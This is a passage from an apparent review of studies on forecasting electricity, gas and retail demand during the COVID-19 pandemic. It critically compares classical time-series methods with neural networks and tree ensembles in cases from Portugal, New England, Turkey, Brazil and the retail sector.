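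*Machine learning models to predict electricity consumption and the impacts of COVID-19*, a master's thesis by Sucena on monthly consumption in Portugal, shows how much extra inputs can distort a comparison. Sucena tested ARIMA models with seasonal terms on the last 24 of 151 months. The MAPE was 4.00% with past consumption alone and 2.14% with gross domestic product (GDP) and wind as additional inputs. Also adding a COVID indicator, daylight and precipitation gave an error of 2.25%, so the indicator brought no visible benefit. The GDP of the month being forecast would not have been available in real time, because statistical offices publish it later.

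### New England: COVID indicators after demand had recovered

*Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (Ghanavati and Mosallaei, 2026) tests whether pandemic data remain useful once behaviour has settled. It compares ten models that forecast total daily demand in the six New England states. Four are ensembles of decision trees. One of these is a random forest, and the other three (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM) are boosted trees, which add together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Two more models are neural networks, an LSTM and a transformer. The remaining four each feed the transformer's summary of the last 30 days into one of the tree models.

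The ten methods include neither a persistence forecast nor a classical method, although the introduction describes ARIMA and exponential smoothing as competitive baselines in stable conditions.

The models had 118 inputs, including weather in six cities, the calendar, and demand 1, 7, 14 and 30 days earlier. Eight were COVID indicators: daily cases and deaths, their averages over 7 and 14 days, and their daily growth rates. The training data ran from February 2020 to March 2022 and the test data from 24 August 2022 to 4 February 2023. Nearly all the training data came from the pandemic, and the test began long after the lockdowns, so no model had to forecast through the abrupt change in demand in March 2020.

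CatBoost had the lowest error, with an RMSE of 8,316 MWh and a MAPE of 1.87%. The transformer had an RMSE of 21,294 MWh and the LSTM 22,808 MWh, both with a MAPE of about 5.4%. The reported share of variance explained implies that the LSTM's RMSE was 79% of the standard deviation of demand in the test period. Repeating the previous day's demand would have given a lower RMSE than the LSTM's if the correlation between successive days was above about 0.69, which is not unusual for daily load.

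The networks may have done badly partly because the data set was small. The transformer takes 30 days of 118 inputs, or 3,540 numbers, for each forecast, and it had only 770 days to train on. The networks may also have had less information than the tree models. Ghanavati and Mosallaei don't make clear whether the networks' input windows included the day to be forecast. If the windows ended the day before, the networks lacked that day's weather and day type, which the tree models had. Adding the transformer's features raised the error of all three kinds of boosted trees and lowered only that of the random forest, by less than 2%, though the researchers conclude that the transformer is valuable for extracting features.

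To see what the indicators contributed, the researchers retrained four models without them, without past demand, and without either. The table shows the RMSE in MWh.

| Model | All inputs | No COVID indicators | No past demand | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 8,316 | 8,177 | 11,310 | 10,641 |
| XGBoost | 9,507 | 9,435 | 11,062 | 11,339 |
| Transformer + CatBoost | 9,026 | 8,898 | 9,728 | 9,957 |
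| Transformer + XGBoost | 9,543 | 9,846 | 10,927 | 10,762 |

Removing the COVID indicators lowered the error of three models by 0.8 to 1.7% and raised that of the fourth by 3.2%. Ghanavati and Mosallaei attribute this to "temporal validity decay", meaning that the models learned how demand responded to the epidemic in 2020 and 2021, then applied that relation after it had ended. This is plausible, but the differences are too small to show it. Retraining XGBoost with the same inputs and settings changed its RMSE by 4.9%, from 9,066 to 9,507 MWh, a larger change than removing the indicators caused in any model. When past demand was also absent, the indicators helped two models and hurt the other two. These results suggest that the indicators made no measurable difference by late 2022, whereas past demand mattered in every case.

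The researchers also used SHAP, a standard method, to divide CatBoost's forecasts into contributions from each input. The growth rate of deaths ranked 48th among the inputs in the training period and 26th in the test period, so the model did respond more to this number when it should have mattered less. This may be partly because percentage growth swings widely when daily counts are small or reports are irregular.

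They also recommend using such indicators during the acute phase of a pandemic. Their data can't support this advice, because the test contains no days from that phase. They matched all inputs to demand by date, so the forecast for a given day apparently used that day's recorded weather and case numbers. An operator issuing the forecast a day earlier would have had to predict both.

### Forecasting the demand that would have occurred without a lockdown

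Some researchers used forecasting models in 2020 to estimate how much a lockdown had changed demand. They estimated the effect as the gap between actual demand and a "counterfactual" forecast of demand without the lockdown. Buechler and colleagues made this forecast with a regression. Prasanna, Grecov and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Global Probabilistic Forecasting*, used DeepAR, a neural forecaster, and compared it with several classical methods.

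DeepAR is an LSTM that outputs a probability distribution for the next value instead of a single number. To forecast further ahead, it draws a value from this distribution, feeds it back in as an input, and repeats this many times to obtain a range of possible paths. It uses one set of weights for all the series. The main classical method it was compared with was TBATS, a form of exponential smoothing that represents daily and weekly cycles with sine and cosine waves and is fitted to each series separately. Neither model received weather data.

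For Europe, Prasanna and colleagues trained their models on hourly load from January 2016 to mid-March 2020 and predicted 16 to 30 March in a single forecast. Nobody can observe what Italian demand would have been without a lockdown, so they tested the models on Sweden's northernmost price zone, which had none. In Australia, they did the same with Tasmania, where they judged the effect of restrictions to be small. They measured total absolute error as a percentage of total demand.

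The ranking differed between Sweden and Tasmania. In Sweden, TBATS had an error of 8.8%, compared with 9.8% for repeating the last season's values and 12.3% for DeepAR. In Tasmania, DeepAR had an error of 5.0%, compared with 8.8% for TBATS and 11.3% for the seasonal repeat. DeepAR scored better on the whole probability distribution in both places because TBATS gave ranges that were too wide. With one region and one period on each continent, these results don't establish that either model is better, even for normal demand.

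The Swedish result also makes the estimated effects of the lockdowns less certain. DeepAR's forecasts implied that median demand fell by 26% in Italy, by 10.5 to 15.4% in Spain, Poland and Switzerland, and by 11.3% in northern Sweden, which had no lockdown. Prasanna and colleagues call the Swedish fall an almost null effect, but it is larger than the estimate for one of the countries that locked down, and their test for a difference from zero gave a p-value of 0.005. Some of the apparent effect elsewhere may therefore be forecast error, for example from a mild or cold fortnight that a model without weather data could not predict.

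A model could score perfectly on this task and still be unable to forecast demand through a break. In the earlier example, where demand falls from 100 to 70, the correct counterfactual forecast stays at 100 throughout the lockdown. A frozen calendar-and-weather model produces that forecast, but it is no use to a grid operator. A persistence forecast would serve the operator well, but it would estimate the lockdown's effect as zero from the second day on.

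## Turkish gas and electricity: studies in which the LSTM won

The most direct evidence in favour of neural forecasters during the pandemic comes from Turkey. In *Comparative analysis of deep learning and classical time series methods*, Ceylan (2023) forecast the country's natural gas demand with an ARIMA model and three machine-learning methods, and an LSTM had the lowest error. Unlike Wang and Wang, who dropped ARIMA from their New York study, Ceylan kept it and tested whether the differences between the models were significant. Researchers working on Turkish electricity also ranked the LSTM first. These results are harder to interpret than they look, mainly because the models were probably trained on pandemic data before testing.

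### Weekly gas demand from the start of the pandemic

Ceylan used two years of gas consumption data from the start of the pandemic. Alakent, Isikli and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Monthly Residential Natural Gas Demand in Two Cities of Turkey*, describe the data as weekly and the forecasts as one week ahead. Two years of weekly data gives about 104 observations, which is very few for a neural network. An LSTM with one input and ten memory cells has 480 weights, not counting its output layer.

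Besides ARIMA and the LSTM, Ceylan tested a nonlinear autoregressive network (NARNN) and support vector regression. The NARNN is an MLP whose inputs are the last few values of the series. Support vector regression fits a smooth function and ignores errors below a set tolerance. On the test data, the LSTM had the lowest RMSE of the four models (9.442) and the highest correlation between forecast and actual demand (0.997).

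The abstract gives no MAE, no errors for the other three models and no unit for the RMSE. It also doesn't describe how Ceylan split the data, tuned the models or chose the terms of the ARIMA model. So the abstract shows that the LSTM won, but not by how much. A gas company would have little reason to switch to the LSTM if ARIMA's RMSE was 9.9, but a very good reason if it was 30.

A correlation of 0.997 is less remarkable for gas than for most series, because heating makes demand rise and fall slowly over the year. If weekly demand followed a smooth yearly wave, repeating last week's value would give a correlation of 0.993 over a full year. Correlation also ignores bias, so forecasts that are always 30 units too high can have a correlation of exactly 1. Electricity demand is harder to forecast. In *The impact of COVID-19 on the electricity demand* (2021), Ceylan tested six methods on Turkish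 electricity under lockdown, none of them an LSTM. The best was a support vector method with a MAPE of 3.69%, and its RMSE was still 37% of the error from always forecasting the average.

Even so, the gas result is good. If the forecasts were unbiased, a correlation of 0.997 implies an RMSE of about 8% of the standard deviation of demand. Persistence would have an error of 12% on the perfectly smooth wave and a larger one on real data, where cold weeks arrive with little warning. An error of 8% is surprisingly low for a model that doesn't know the coming week's weather. The weather in the test weeks may have been unusually steady, or the weeks may have been split randomly into training and test sets, which the abstract doesn't rule out.

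Ceylan tested the ranking with pairwise Diebold-Mariano tests and with the Nemenyi test, which ranks all the models on each case and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If the test set was the last fifth of the data, or 21 weeks, and each week counted as a case, a difference in average rank between two of the four models would have to be about one place to be significant at the 5% level. The tests largely rule out luck in a few weeks as the reason the LSTM won, provided that errors in neighbouring weeks were not strongly related. They don't show whether a better ARIMA model, or retraining the network from different random starting weights, would have changed the ranking.

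### How an LSTM could do better than ARIMA

Özbay and Dalcali (2021), in *Effects of COVID-19 on electric energy consumption in Turkey*, give the standard equations of an LSTM. At each step the network combines the new input xₜ, such as last week's demand, with its own previous output hₜ₋₁:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)
- candidate value: c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_c)
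- memory: cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)
- output: hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets the weights W and the constants b. After the last step, a weighted sum of the outputs gives the forecast.

If the gates were constant and i equalled 1 − f, the memory equation would give an exponentially smoothed average of the candidate values. In an LSTM, however, the gates depend on the data, so the network can forget quickly in some conditions and slowly in others. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 66% of the old memory remains after four weeks, compared with about 6% with a gate of 0.5.

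A linear ARIMA model reacts the same way at every level of demand. If its coefficient on last week's demand is 0.8, a fall of 10 last week lowers the next forecast by 8, in both January and July. Gas demand probably doesn't work like this. *Forecasting Models for Daily Natural Gas Consumption Considering Periodic Variations* shows that in Turkish residential areas, heating dominates winter consumption and hides other effects, while weekend and holiday effects appear in summer. A fall of 10 in January may only reflect a mild week, whereas in July it is more likely to come from reduced activity and could last as long as the restrictions do. An LSTM can learn to lower the next forecast by less when demand is high.

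The NARNN can learn this too, because it is also a nonlinear function of recent demand. Its score would help explain the LSTM's advantage over ARIMA. If the NARNN scored close to the LSTM, most of the gain probably came from nonlinearity, and if it scored close to ARIMA, the LSTM's longer memory is the likelier cause.

Neither network could respond to a cold front or a curfew before it affected demand unless its inputs included weather or restrictions. Alakent and colleagues discuss Ceylan's study alongside others that rely mainly on past consumption, so it probably used neither. If so, it at least avoids one common source of unfairness. Alakent and colleagues point out that many Turkish gas studies used the weather actually recorded in the test period.

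Classical methods other than ARIMA can also represent a response that varies, as long as the forecaster writes it into the model. The gas model with the winter and summer patterns is a classical model that adds up sine and cosine waves whose size can change over the year, and includes the deviation from a comfortable temperature. In *Forecasting Hourly Electricity Demand Under COVID-19 Restrictions*, Kök, Yükseltan and colleagues (2022) put classes of restriction into a linear regression and found that age-specific curfews and complete lockdowns had different effects on weekdays and weekends. The LSTM's advantage is that it can learn such effects without the forecaster specifying them beforehand, which matters most when there is plenty of data.

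### Across the break, or within the new regime

In March 2020, forecasters had to predict demand after a sudden break, using models trained only on data from before it. By late 2021, they could train on more than a year of pandemic data and forecast within the new regime. A model that is good at one of these tasks can be bad at the other.

In the earlier example of a fall from 100 to 70, the fixed autoregression kept missing by 15. The same kind of model has no systematic error once it is refitted on enough data from after the fall, but a test that starts after the refit doesn't include the errors made before it.

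Ceylan's data start with the pandemic, so none of the four models was trained on demand from 2019. If the test covered the last fifth of the data, it began about 19 months after the pandemic did. In that case, the result is useful to a gas company that, in autumn 2021, no longer trusts its older data and wants to train a model only on recent data. It is of very little use for judging forecasts in April 2020, when the data needed to train this LSTM didn't exist yet.

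The best argument for still treating the result as evidence of robustness is that restrictions came and went during the pandemic, and each change was a smaller break. A network trained on the first restrictions might detect the start of the next ones from the way demand begins to fall, which a linear model with fixed coefficients can't do to the same extent. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' errors in the weeks just after each change in restrictions with their errors in other weeks. If the LSTM's lead grew in the weeks after a change, that would be evidence that it handles breaks better, though only breaks of a kind already in its training data.

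### Was ARIMA a strong enough opponent?

The usual complaint about comparisons like Ceylan's is that the ARIMA model may have lacked seasonal terms. For weekly data with a yearly season, a simple seasonal ARIMA model forecasts

demand = last week + (same week last year − the week before that) + corrections for past errors

so it needs 53 weeks of data before it can make its first forecast. With 83 training weeks, that leaves 30 to estimate the corrections. It would also copy its seasonal changes from the first pandemic year, which was hardly a typical one.

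Missing seasonal terms may matter less for weekly gas demand than they seem to. A non-seasonal autoregression with two past values can follow a smooth yearly wave exactly. To forecast the next week's deviation from the mean, it multiplies the latest week's deviation by 1.985 and subtracts the deviation from the week before. Noise makes this rule less accurate in practice, but a plain ARIMA model can still capture some of the seasonal pattern in heating demand.

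Starting the data in 2020 is probably the larger handicap. A forecaster could have estimated the shape of a normal winter from earlier years and let only the level adapt, as Obst and colleagues did with their French GAM. But older data do not always help. Alakent and colleagues fitted a model to monthly data going back to 2014, and its one-month-ahead forecasts for Bursa and Kayseri were too low in the winter of 2021–22, possibly because of economic conditions during the pandemic. A chronological test on the last fifth of Ceylan's data would fall in roughly that winter.

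Their study also shows how much the choice of classical method matters. They trained several models on data up to the end of 2022 and forecast all of the next 19 months at once, without weather data. The table gives each model's RMSE in millions of cubic metres a month.

| Method | Bursa | Kayseri |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 19.2 | 10.8 |
| Exponential smoothing | 20.4 | 8.3 |
| TBATS | 14.9 | 6.8 |
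| Weighted combination of forecasts | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Locally refitted Gaussian process | 12.7 | 5.1 |

The Gaussian process is their own proposal. For each month to be forecast, it fits a smooth surface to the same season in earlier years and to the latest months. TBATS, also a classical method, had an error 23% lower than seasonal ARIMA's in Bursa and 37% lower in Kayseri. If Ceylan's LSTM beat ARIMA by a similar margin, another classical method might have matched it.

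A hybrid may do better than either kind of model alone. *Forecasting daily natural gas consumption with regression, time series and machine learning* reports that combining a neural network with a seasonal ARIMA model that uses outside inputs gave the best results for daily Turkish gas demand.

It is unclear from Ceylan's abstract whether ARIMA and the LSTM were re-estimated equally often. If all four models forecast one week ahead, the comparison at least avoids the common mistake of having ARIMA forecast the whole test period at once while the network receives each new observation. On the smooth yearly wave, persistence (repeating the last value) gives an error more than nine times as large at ten weeks as at one week. Persistence is not among the methods named in the abstract, so the obvious check on the correlation of 0.997 is missing.

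### Daily electricity: the same ranking, with less to go on

Sözen, Izgec and colleagues (2021), in *Overview, modeling and forecasting the effects of COVID-19 pandemic on energy market*, compared ARIMA, a NARNN and an LSTM on Turkey's daily electricity demand and found the LSTM most accurate. Their abstract reports no error figures, training split, forecast horizon, tuning procedure or significance test.

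It isn't even clear that their models had to forecast the disruption. They describe their data from the early pandemic as limited, and their separate forecasts of monthly power generation start in April 2020, which suggests that the monthly data ended in March. If the daily data also ended in March, there was little disruption to forecast. According to Özbay and Dalcali, Turkish consumption in March 2020 was only 0.2% below that of March 2019, and the large fall, of 15.5%, came in April.

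Seasonal terms matter more for daily electricity demand than for weekly gas demand, because the daily series has a sharp weekly pattern. Suppose demand every week is 100 on working days, 90 on Saturdays and 80 on Sundays. The simplest ARIMA model, which repeats yesterday's value, is off by 5.7 on average. A model that repeats the value from the same day last week makes no errors, and an LSTM with a week of input can learn to do the same. The LSTM would then easily beat the simplest ARIMA model, but a seasonal ARIMA model could do just as well.

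The problem has continued since the pandemic. In *Comparative Analysis of Time Series Forecasting Models for Hourly Energy Demand*, Alhaj Omar (2025) compared an LSTM with four classical models on hourly Turkish demand. The LSTM won with a MAPE of 1.02%, but none of the four is named as a seasonal model, although hourly demand has both daily and weekly cycles.

Some of Sözen's team had already tested the same three methods on COVID-19 case counts in eight countries, in *Comparative analysis and forecasting of COVID-19 cases in various European countries* (2020). The LSTM came first there too, although case counts and electricity demand have little in common. The LSTM may be good at forecasting both, or the team may have set up ARIMA in a similar way each time.

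Özbay and Dalcali report their errors in more detail, but they compared the LSTM only with another network. This was a NARX network, which is a NARNN with outside inputs. Both networks received the calendar, the temperature, the restrictions in force and the past month's consumption. The researchers trained each one five times from different random starting weights, with these MAPEs:

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
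|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARX | 1.35% | 1.05% | 0.95% | 1.57% | 1.07% | 1.20% |
| LSTM | 0.99% | 0.97% | 0.88% | 1.24% | 1.45% | 1.11% |

They conclude that the LSTM performs better. The mean errors of the LSTM and NARX networks differ by only 0.09 points, about 0.6 times the standard error of the difference, and the worst LSTM run had a larger error than four of the five NARX runs. If each network had been run only once, either could have had the lower error.

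The size of the errors is more puzzling. Özbay and Dalcali write that they trained the networks on 2019 data and then forecast from January 2020 onwards, feeding each forecast back in as an input. If so, the networks forecast across the break without updates, and an error near 1% would be far better than anything the French models achieved in the first month of lockdown. But a forecast at the level of April 2019 would have been 18% too high in April 2020, which alone adds 4.6 points to the average error over January to April. The networks also can't have learned the effect of a curfew from the 2019 data, since there were no curfews that year. If the restrictions input was zero on every training day, training would have left its weights at their random starting values.

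The paper also lists pandemic curfews among the data that the researchers divided into training, validation and test sets. The most likely explanation is therefore that the training data included some lockdown days, or that the reported errors cover different days from those described. If the training data did include lockdown days, the networks were predicting demand for days in the same period as lockdown days they had already seen. They would still have had few examples of the strictest measures to learn from, because the general curfews in 31 provinces covered only eight days of April.

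## Retail and beverage sales

Researchers who studied sales forecasts during the pandemic had poorer data on demand than those who studied electricity. Electricity meters measure nearly all the power people want to use, but sales records include only what customers found in stock, and in spring 2020 many customers could not find what they wanted. Few of the sales studies compared neural forecasters directly with classical methods.

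### Many short series, and a break that reverses

A retailer has a sales series for every product in every shop, while a national grid has one load series that goes back many years. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in Southeast Europe with 46,841 daily series for hygiene products alone. The average series covers 727 days, 492 of them without a sale. A single series like this has too few sales to show a weekly pattern or the effect of a discount, so retailers often train one model on many series together. This doesn't give the model more examples of breaks in demand, because the lockdown reached every series in the same few weeks.

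The lockdown also moved sales series in different directions. Fildes and colleagues mention sudden changes in sales of face masks, hand sanitiser, jigsaw puzzles and cat litter boxes, while shops near offices and stations lost their commuters. Part of the demand moved online. In China, online sales rose by 7.3% in the first half of 2020 while total retail sales fell by 9.9%. A forecaster who has only the shops' sales can't tell which customers stopped buying and which ordered the same goods online. Fildes and colleagues expected that linking the two channels would improve forecasts, but found no research that had tried it.

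Panic buying causes a further problem because it brings forward some later purchases, so sales slump afterwards. Suppose a product sells 100 units a week. Customers buy 200 a week for two weeks, then 50 a week for four weeks while they use up their stocks, and then 100 again. Average sales over the first six weeks are still 100. A persistence forecast misses by 100 units in the first week, 150 in the third and 50 in the seventh. A forecast fixed at 100 has a larger total error over the seven weeks (400 units against 300) but a smaller total squared error. Fast adaptation greatly improved forecasts of French electricity demand, which stayed low for weeks, but its benefit is less clear when sales jump and then fall below normal.

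### What an empty shelf does to the data

Suppose a shop usually sells 20 packs of toilet paper a day, and demand suddenly rises to 50. The shelf holds 30 packs, and deliveries stop for two days.

| Day | True demand | Packs on the shelf | Recorded sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Recorded sales average 15 packs a day from day 2 to day 5, a fall of 25%, although demand has risen by 150%. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.3, starting from 20 packs, forecasts 16.9 packs for day 6. With the true demand as input, it would forecast 42.8. A neural network trained on recorded sales has the same problem, and a more flexible network would only fit the wrong numbers more closely.

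Stock-outs also distort the scoring. A persistence forecast for day 4 is 0 and recorded sales are 0, so the error is 0 even though customers wanted 50 packs.

Fildes and colleagues advise retailers to mark the zero sales during closures and stock-outs as invalid, along with the panic purchases that led up to the stock-outs. Leaving out only days 3 and 4 raises the smoothing forecast for day 6 to 25.1. This is still far too low, because the shop sold out on days 2 and 5, so sales on those days show only that demand was at least 30. A statistical model can use this information if the forecaster fits it to such days using the probability that demand is at least as large as the stock, instead of the probability that demand equals recorded sales. The same change works in a neural network that outputs a probability distribution. Either way, the retailer needs reliable stock records, and Hobor and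 colleagues call errors in such records a well-documented problem.

Fildes and colleagues expect shorter opening hours, limits on the number of customers and mask rules to be harder to account for than shop closures, which are easy to identify.

### Beverages in Brazil and clothes in Turkey

De Macêdo and Souto Maior (2025), in *Comparing classical time-series models and machine learning for demand forecast*, forecast demand at a beverage distribution centre in Brazil. They compared two classical methods, ARIMA and Holt-Winters (exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality), with two machine-learning methods, support vector machines and random forests. The forecasts went up to 15 months ahead and covered periods before and after the pandemic began, and before and after vaccination. ARIMA and the support vector machine did best overall, but no model was strictly better than the others.

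This is fair evidence for ARIMA against machine learning in general, but the study included no neural network, and its abstract reports no forecast errors. The nine series also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap. One is total volume, two split it into beer and non-alcoholic drinks, and six split it by sales channel. If the channels add up to the total, two of the series can be calculated from the other seven. None of these methods could have anticipated the lockdown in a forecast made in early 2020 for the following 15 months, so the most accurate one may simply have happened to forecast low or high.

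In *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, Tabak Kizgin, Alp and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network (an MLP) with six other methods, including the boosted trees LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, on the sales of a Turkish women's clothing chain with 284 stores. The inputs included the product, the store type, local GDP per head, the number of women aged 18 to 45 nearby and the store's storage area. The table shows the method they name as best in each category, by share of variance explained (R²) and by MAPE.

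| Category | Highest R² | Lowest MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Accessories | MLP, 0.68 | MLP, 20% |
| Bottom wear | MLP, 0.74 | XGBoost, 38% |
| Outerwear | MLP, 0.93 | LightGBM, 11% |
| One-piece | XGBoost, 0.92 | CatBoost, 33% |
| Top wear | Gradient boosting, 0.94 | CatBoost, 21% |
| Shoes | MLP, 0.92 | MLP, 20% |

The MLP explains the most variance in four of the six categories, while a form of boosted trees has the lowest MAPE in four. The researchers conclude that gradient boosting and CatBoost did best where the pandemic changed sales most, and the MLP where sales remained steady. But they measured change in absolute amounts, so the categories that sold most also appear to have changed most. In relative terms, sales of shoes and accessories changed substantially. Sales of boots and cosmetics fell by more than half, and those of scarves, hats and similar items rose by over 35%. The MLP may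 be better suited to low-volume categories, or it may have done well by chance, but the results don't link its success to steady sales.

A high R² is also less impressive when shops differ greatly in size, because a model can explain much of the variance by learning which shops are large. Before the pandemic, stores that sold only the chain's most luxurious brand averaged 32,046 units, while those that sold only one of its other brands averaged 7,735. The comparison includes no classical method or persistence forecast, so it doesn't show how much more the models learned.

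Tabak Kizgin and colleagues write that they used data from 2017 to 2022 to predict sales in 2023, but they also describe sales data that end in December 2022 and a split into training and test sets. It is therefore unclear which months the errors cover. If the errors cover 2023, the models had almost three years of pandemic data to learn from and, as in Ceylan's gas study, did not have to forecast across the break.

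*Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) comes closest to a before-and-after test of large neural forecasters. It uses sales data from a distributor in Bosnia and Herzegovina to compare two of Amazon's networks with Prophet, which adds up a trend, seasonal curves and holiday effects much as a GAM does. DeepAR+ is a commercial version of the DeepAR network that Prasanna and colleagues used, and CNN-QR is a convolutional network that forecasts percentiles. For the most popular items, errors in the first 12 months of the pandemic were about the same as in the 12 months before, or slightly lower, which the paper attributes mostly to the longer sales history. It concludes that the approach copes well with unexpected changes.

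A full year is too long a window to support this. If errors doubled for six weeks and were normal for the other 46, the annual average would rise by only 12%, and a longer history could easily offset that. Popular items are also the easiest to forecast.

### Correcting a fashion forecast during the lockdown

*Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* (Sleiman, Mazyad and colleagues, 2022) describes a French fashion retailer that had to forecast sales during the disruption. In week 18 of 2020, two weeks before its shops reopened, the retailer needed to know what it could still sell from its spring collection. Most fashion products are new each season and have no sales history, so the researchers started from similar products. They grouped the 2019 products into four typical sales profiles, such as early-season or steady sellers, and trained a classifier to assign each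 new product to a profile based on features such as its material and the week it went on sale.

This gave a forecast for a normal year. To correct it, they used online sales, which had dropped between weeks 6 and 13 and recovered from week 13 to week 17. For the recovery weeks, they computed the ratio of actual to forecast sales, or the difference between them, and fitted a straight line or a gentle curve to it over time:

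correction in week w = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w²

They extended this curve to the following weeks and applied it to the normal-year forecast. The method resembles an intercept correction, except that the correction can grow or shrink.

Over weeks 17 to 21, the correction lowered the RMSE for all four profiles in all four product families, by 32% to 99%. The largest reductions are probably due in large part to the benchmark, because the uncorrected forecast did not account for anything that had happened since week 6. Almost any use of recent sales would have improved on it. Sleiman and colleagues did not test a simpler update on those weeks, such as repeating the latest week's sales. They warn that the method needs a sales channel that stays open and suits only short horizons, since the effect of a crisis may fade.

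The researchers tried a neural network (an MLP) for the first step, assigning products to profiles. It had the lowest accuracy of the four classifiers in every product family, for example 56% for trousers against 70% for a random forest. The MLP had only 258 pairs of trousers from 2019 to learn from, and the test involved no pandemic data, so the result reflects its performance on small data sets and doesn't show how it handles a break in demand.

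### Web searches in place of sales

*Forecasting and planning during a pandemic* (Nikolopoulos, Punia and colleagues, 2020) estimated excess demand from Google searches because planners in April 2020 did not yet have sales data for the lockdown. The paper also ranks 52 models, including an LSTM, but by how well they forecast the growth of COVID-19 cases in five countries, not demand for goods. On weekly data, the LSTM's error was 1.9 times that of a naive forecast. On daily data, it was 0.32 times the naive error, compared with 0.33 for ARIMA and 0.26 for a seven-day moving average.

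The demand model is a small regression:

excess demand = a × earlier growth in cases + n × lockdown

where "lockdown" is 1 while restrictions are in force and 0 otherwise. For excess demand, Nikolopoulos and colleagues substituted daily searches for three products in each of four sectors, for example bread, meat and vegetables for groceries. The estimates of n for groceries ran from 65 in Singapore to 89 in Germany and the United States. In their simulations, demand for groceries and electronics rose under lockdown, demand for fashion and cars fell, and an earlier lockdown led to more excess demand for groceries.

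The estimates of n are hard to interpret as excess demand because the regression has no constant. Google scales searches from 0 to 100. If searches for bread stayed at 80 before and during the lockdown, and case growth was near zero during the lockdown, the regression would still give an n of about 80. The estimate therefore includes the normal level of searches, unless the researchers subtracted that level first, which their formula doesn't show. This would explain why n is also positive for fashion and cars in all five countries. The finding about early lockdowns also largely follows from the equation, since a positive n adds demand on every day of restrictions.

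Nikolopoulos and colleagues write that their models "rightly predicted the panic buying effect", but they checked this against press reports, not sales. People may also search for a product because they can't find it in the shops, so searches could reveal some of the demand that stock-outs hide. To convert searches into units, however, forecasters need sales data from a period when the shelves were full.

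### Judgement and machine learning at retailers

According to Fildes and colleagues, planners' judgement replaced models for many products in the first phase of the pandemic. Later, some of the old patterns, such as seasonality, remained usable, but the level of sales had changed. Fildes and colleagues found no published method for combining a model's seasonal pattern with a planner's view of the level, beyond the usual ways of averaging forecasts. They suspect that companies weight the two sources far from optimally, but they also call "premature abandonment of all model based forecasting" dangerous. In one of the few case studies they cite, the online furniture retailer Wayfair combined executives' judgement with dynamic factor models, which describe many series through a few shared movements.

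A planner also has to decide which changes will last. Early in the pandemic, discounts on staples like olive oil had enormous effects because people were hoarding, and a model trained on those weeks would expect the same from the next discount. Fildes and colleagues suggest adding indicators for the phases of the pandemic and letting them alter the effect of promotions:

sales = a + b × promotion + c × lockdown + d × lockdown × promotion

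When the lockdown ends, the terms with c and d drop out, leaving the normal effect b. For a lasting change, such as greater demand for hand sanitiser, the forecaster can leave the indicator on. But the number of coefficients grows rapidly, and each is estimated from only a few weeks of data.

In their 2019 review, Fildes and colleagues thought the evidence for machine learning was weak. By 2021, partly because of the M5 competition, they considered it more accurate on average, provided that one model learns from many related series. In tests by Ma and Fildes, machine-learning models trained on one series at a time did worse than a simple regression. Exponential smoothing had the worst average error in those tests, but it was the most accurate more often than any other method. This research isn't about the pandemic, so it doesn't show how the models react to a sudden break in demand. Better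 forecasts also don't always matter in practice. If a shop sells 0.2 units of a product between deliveries and has to order 24 at a time, it hardly matters whether the average error is 150% or 350%.

### What delivery firms reported

The demand model at DoorDash, an American food delivery company, consists of boosted trees, not a neural network. Cai (2020) explains in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* that the model had learned a pattern of people eating out more from March to May, so it severely underestimated orders in 2020, though it later partly recovered. In a three-week test, the old model's forecasts were within the company's target range 67% of the time, compared with 95% for a retrained model. If each day counts once, these figures correspond to 14 and 20 of the 21 days.

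Extending the old model's training data from the last eight weeks to a year improved it significantly. Using less of the data from before the pandemic, or from its first weeks, either made no difference or made the model worse. Cai also changed the model's settings and inputs, so the longer history accounts for only part of the gain.

The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. One measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure was back to about 85%. DoorDash also shortened the data for its delivery time predictions, from three months to as little as two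 days, because the roads had emptied, one of its executives told Fortune (2021).

The best length of training history probably depends on what else the model has to learn. Demand for meals has weekly and seasonal patterns that take a long time to observe, and inputs such as orders from three days earlier already reflect the new level of demand. By contrast, whether a shop has toilet paper in stock depends mostly on what happened there in the past week.

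Neither company describes the model behind its figures as neural, and no large retailer or delivery firm appears to have published error figures for a neural demand forecaster in 2020. In September 2021, Fildes and colleagues wrote that they had found no research on how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers. They suspect that the forecasters were too busy to work with academics.

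### Accuracy in physical shops today

Hobor and colleagues recently compared the methods on shop sales, though not in a lockdown. They forecast 26 weeks of daily sales and scored the weekly totals. The networks included N-BEATS, the related N-HiTS, which works at several time scales, and the temporal fusion transformer (TFT). The table gives the RMSE for two of their four set-ups. In the second, a separate network had filled gaps in the training data.

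| Method | One model per product group | One model for all, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.83 | 6.11 |
| LightGBM | 4.85 | 7.93 |
| TFT | 7.77 | 7.13 |
| N-HiTS | 12.76 | 7.79 |
| N-BEATS | 13.63 | 7.85 |

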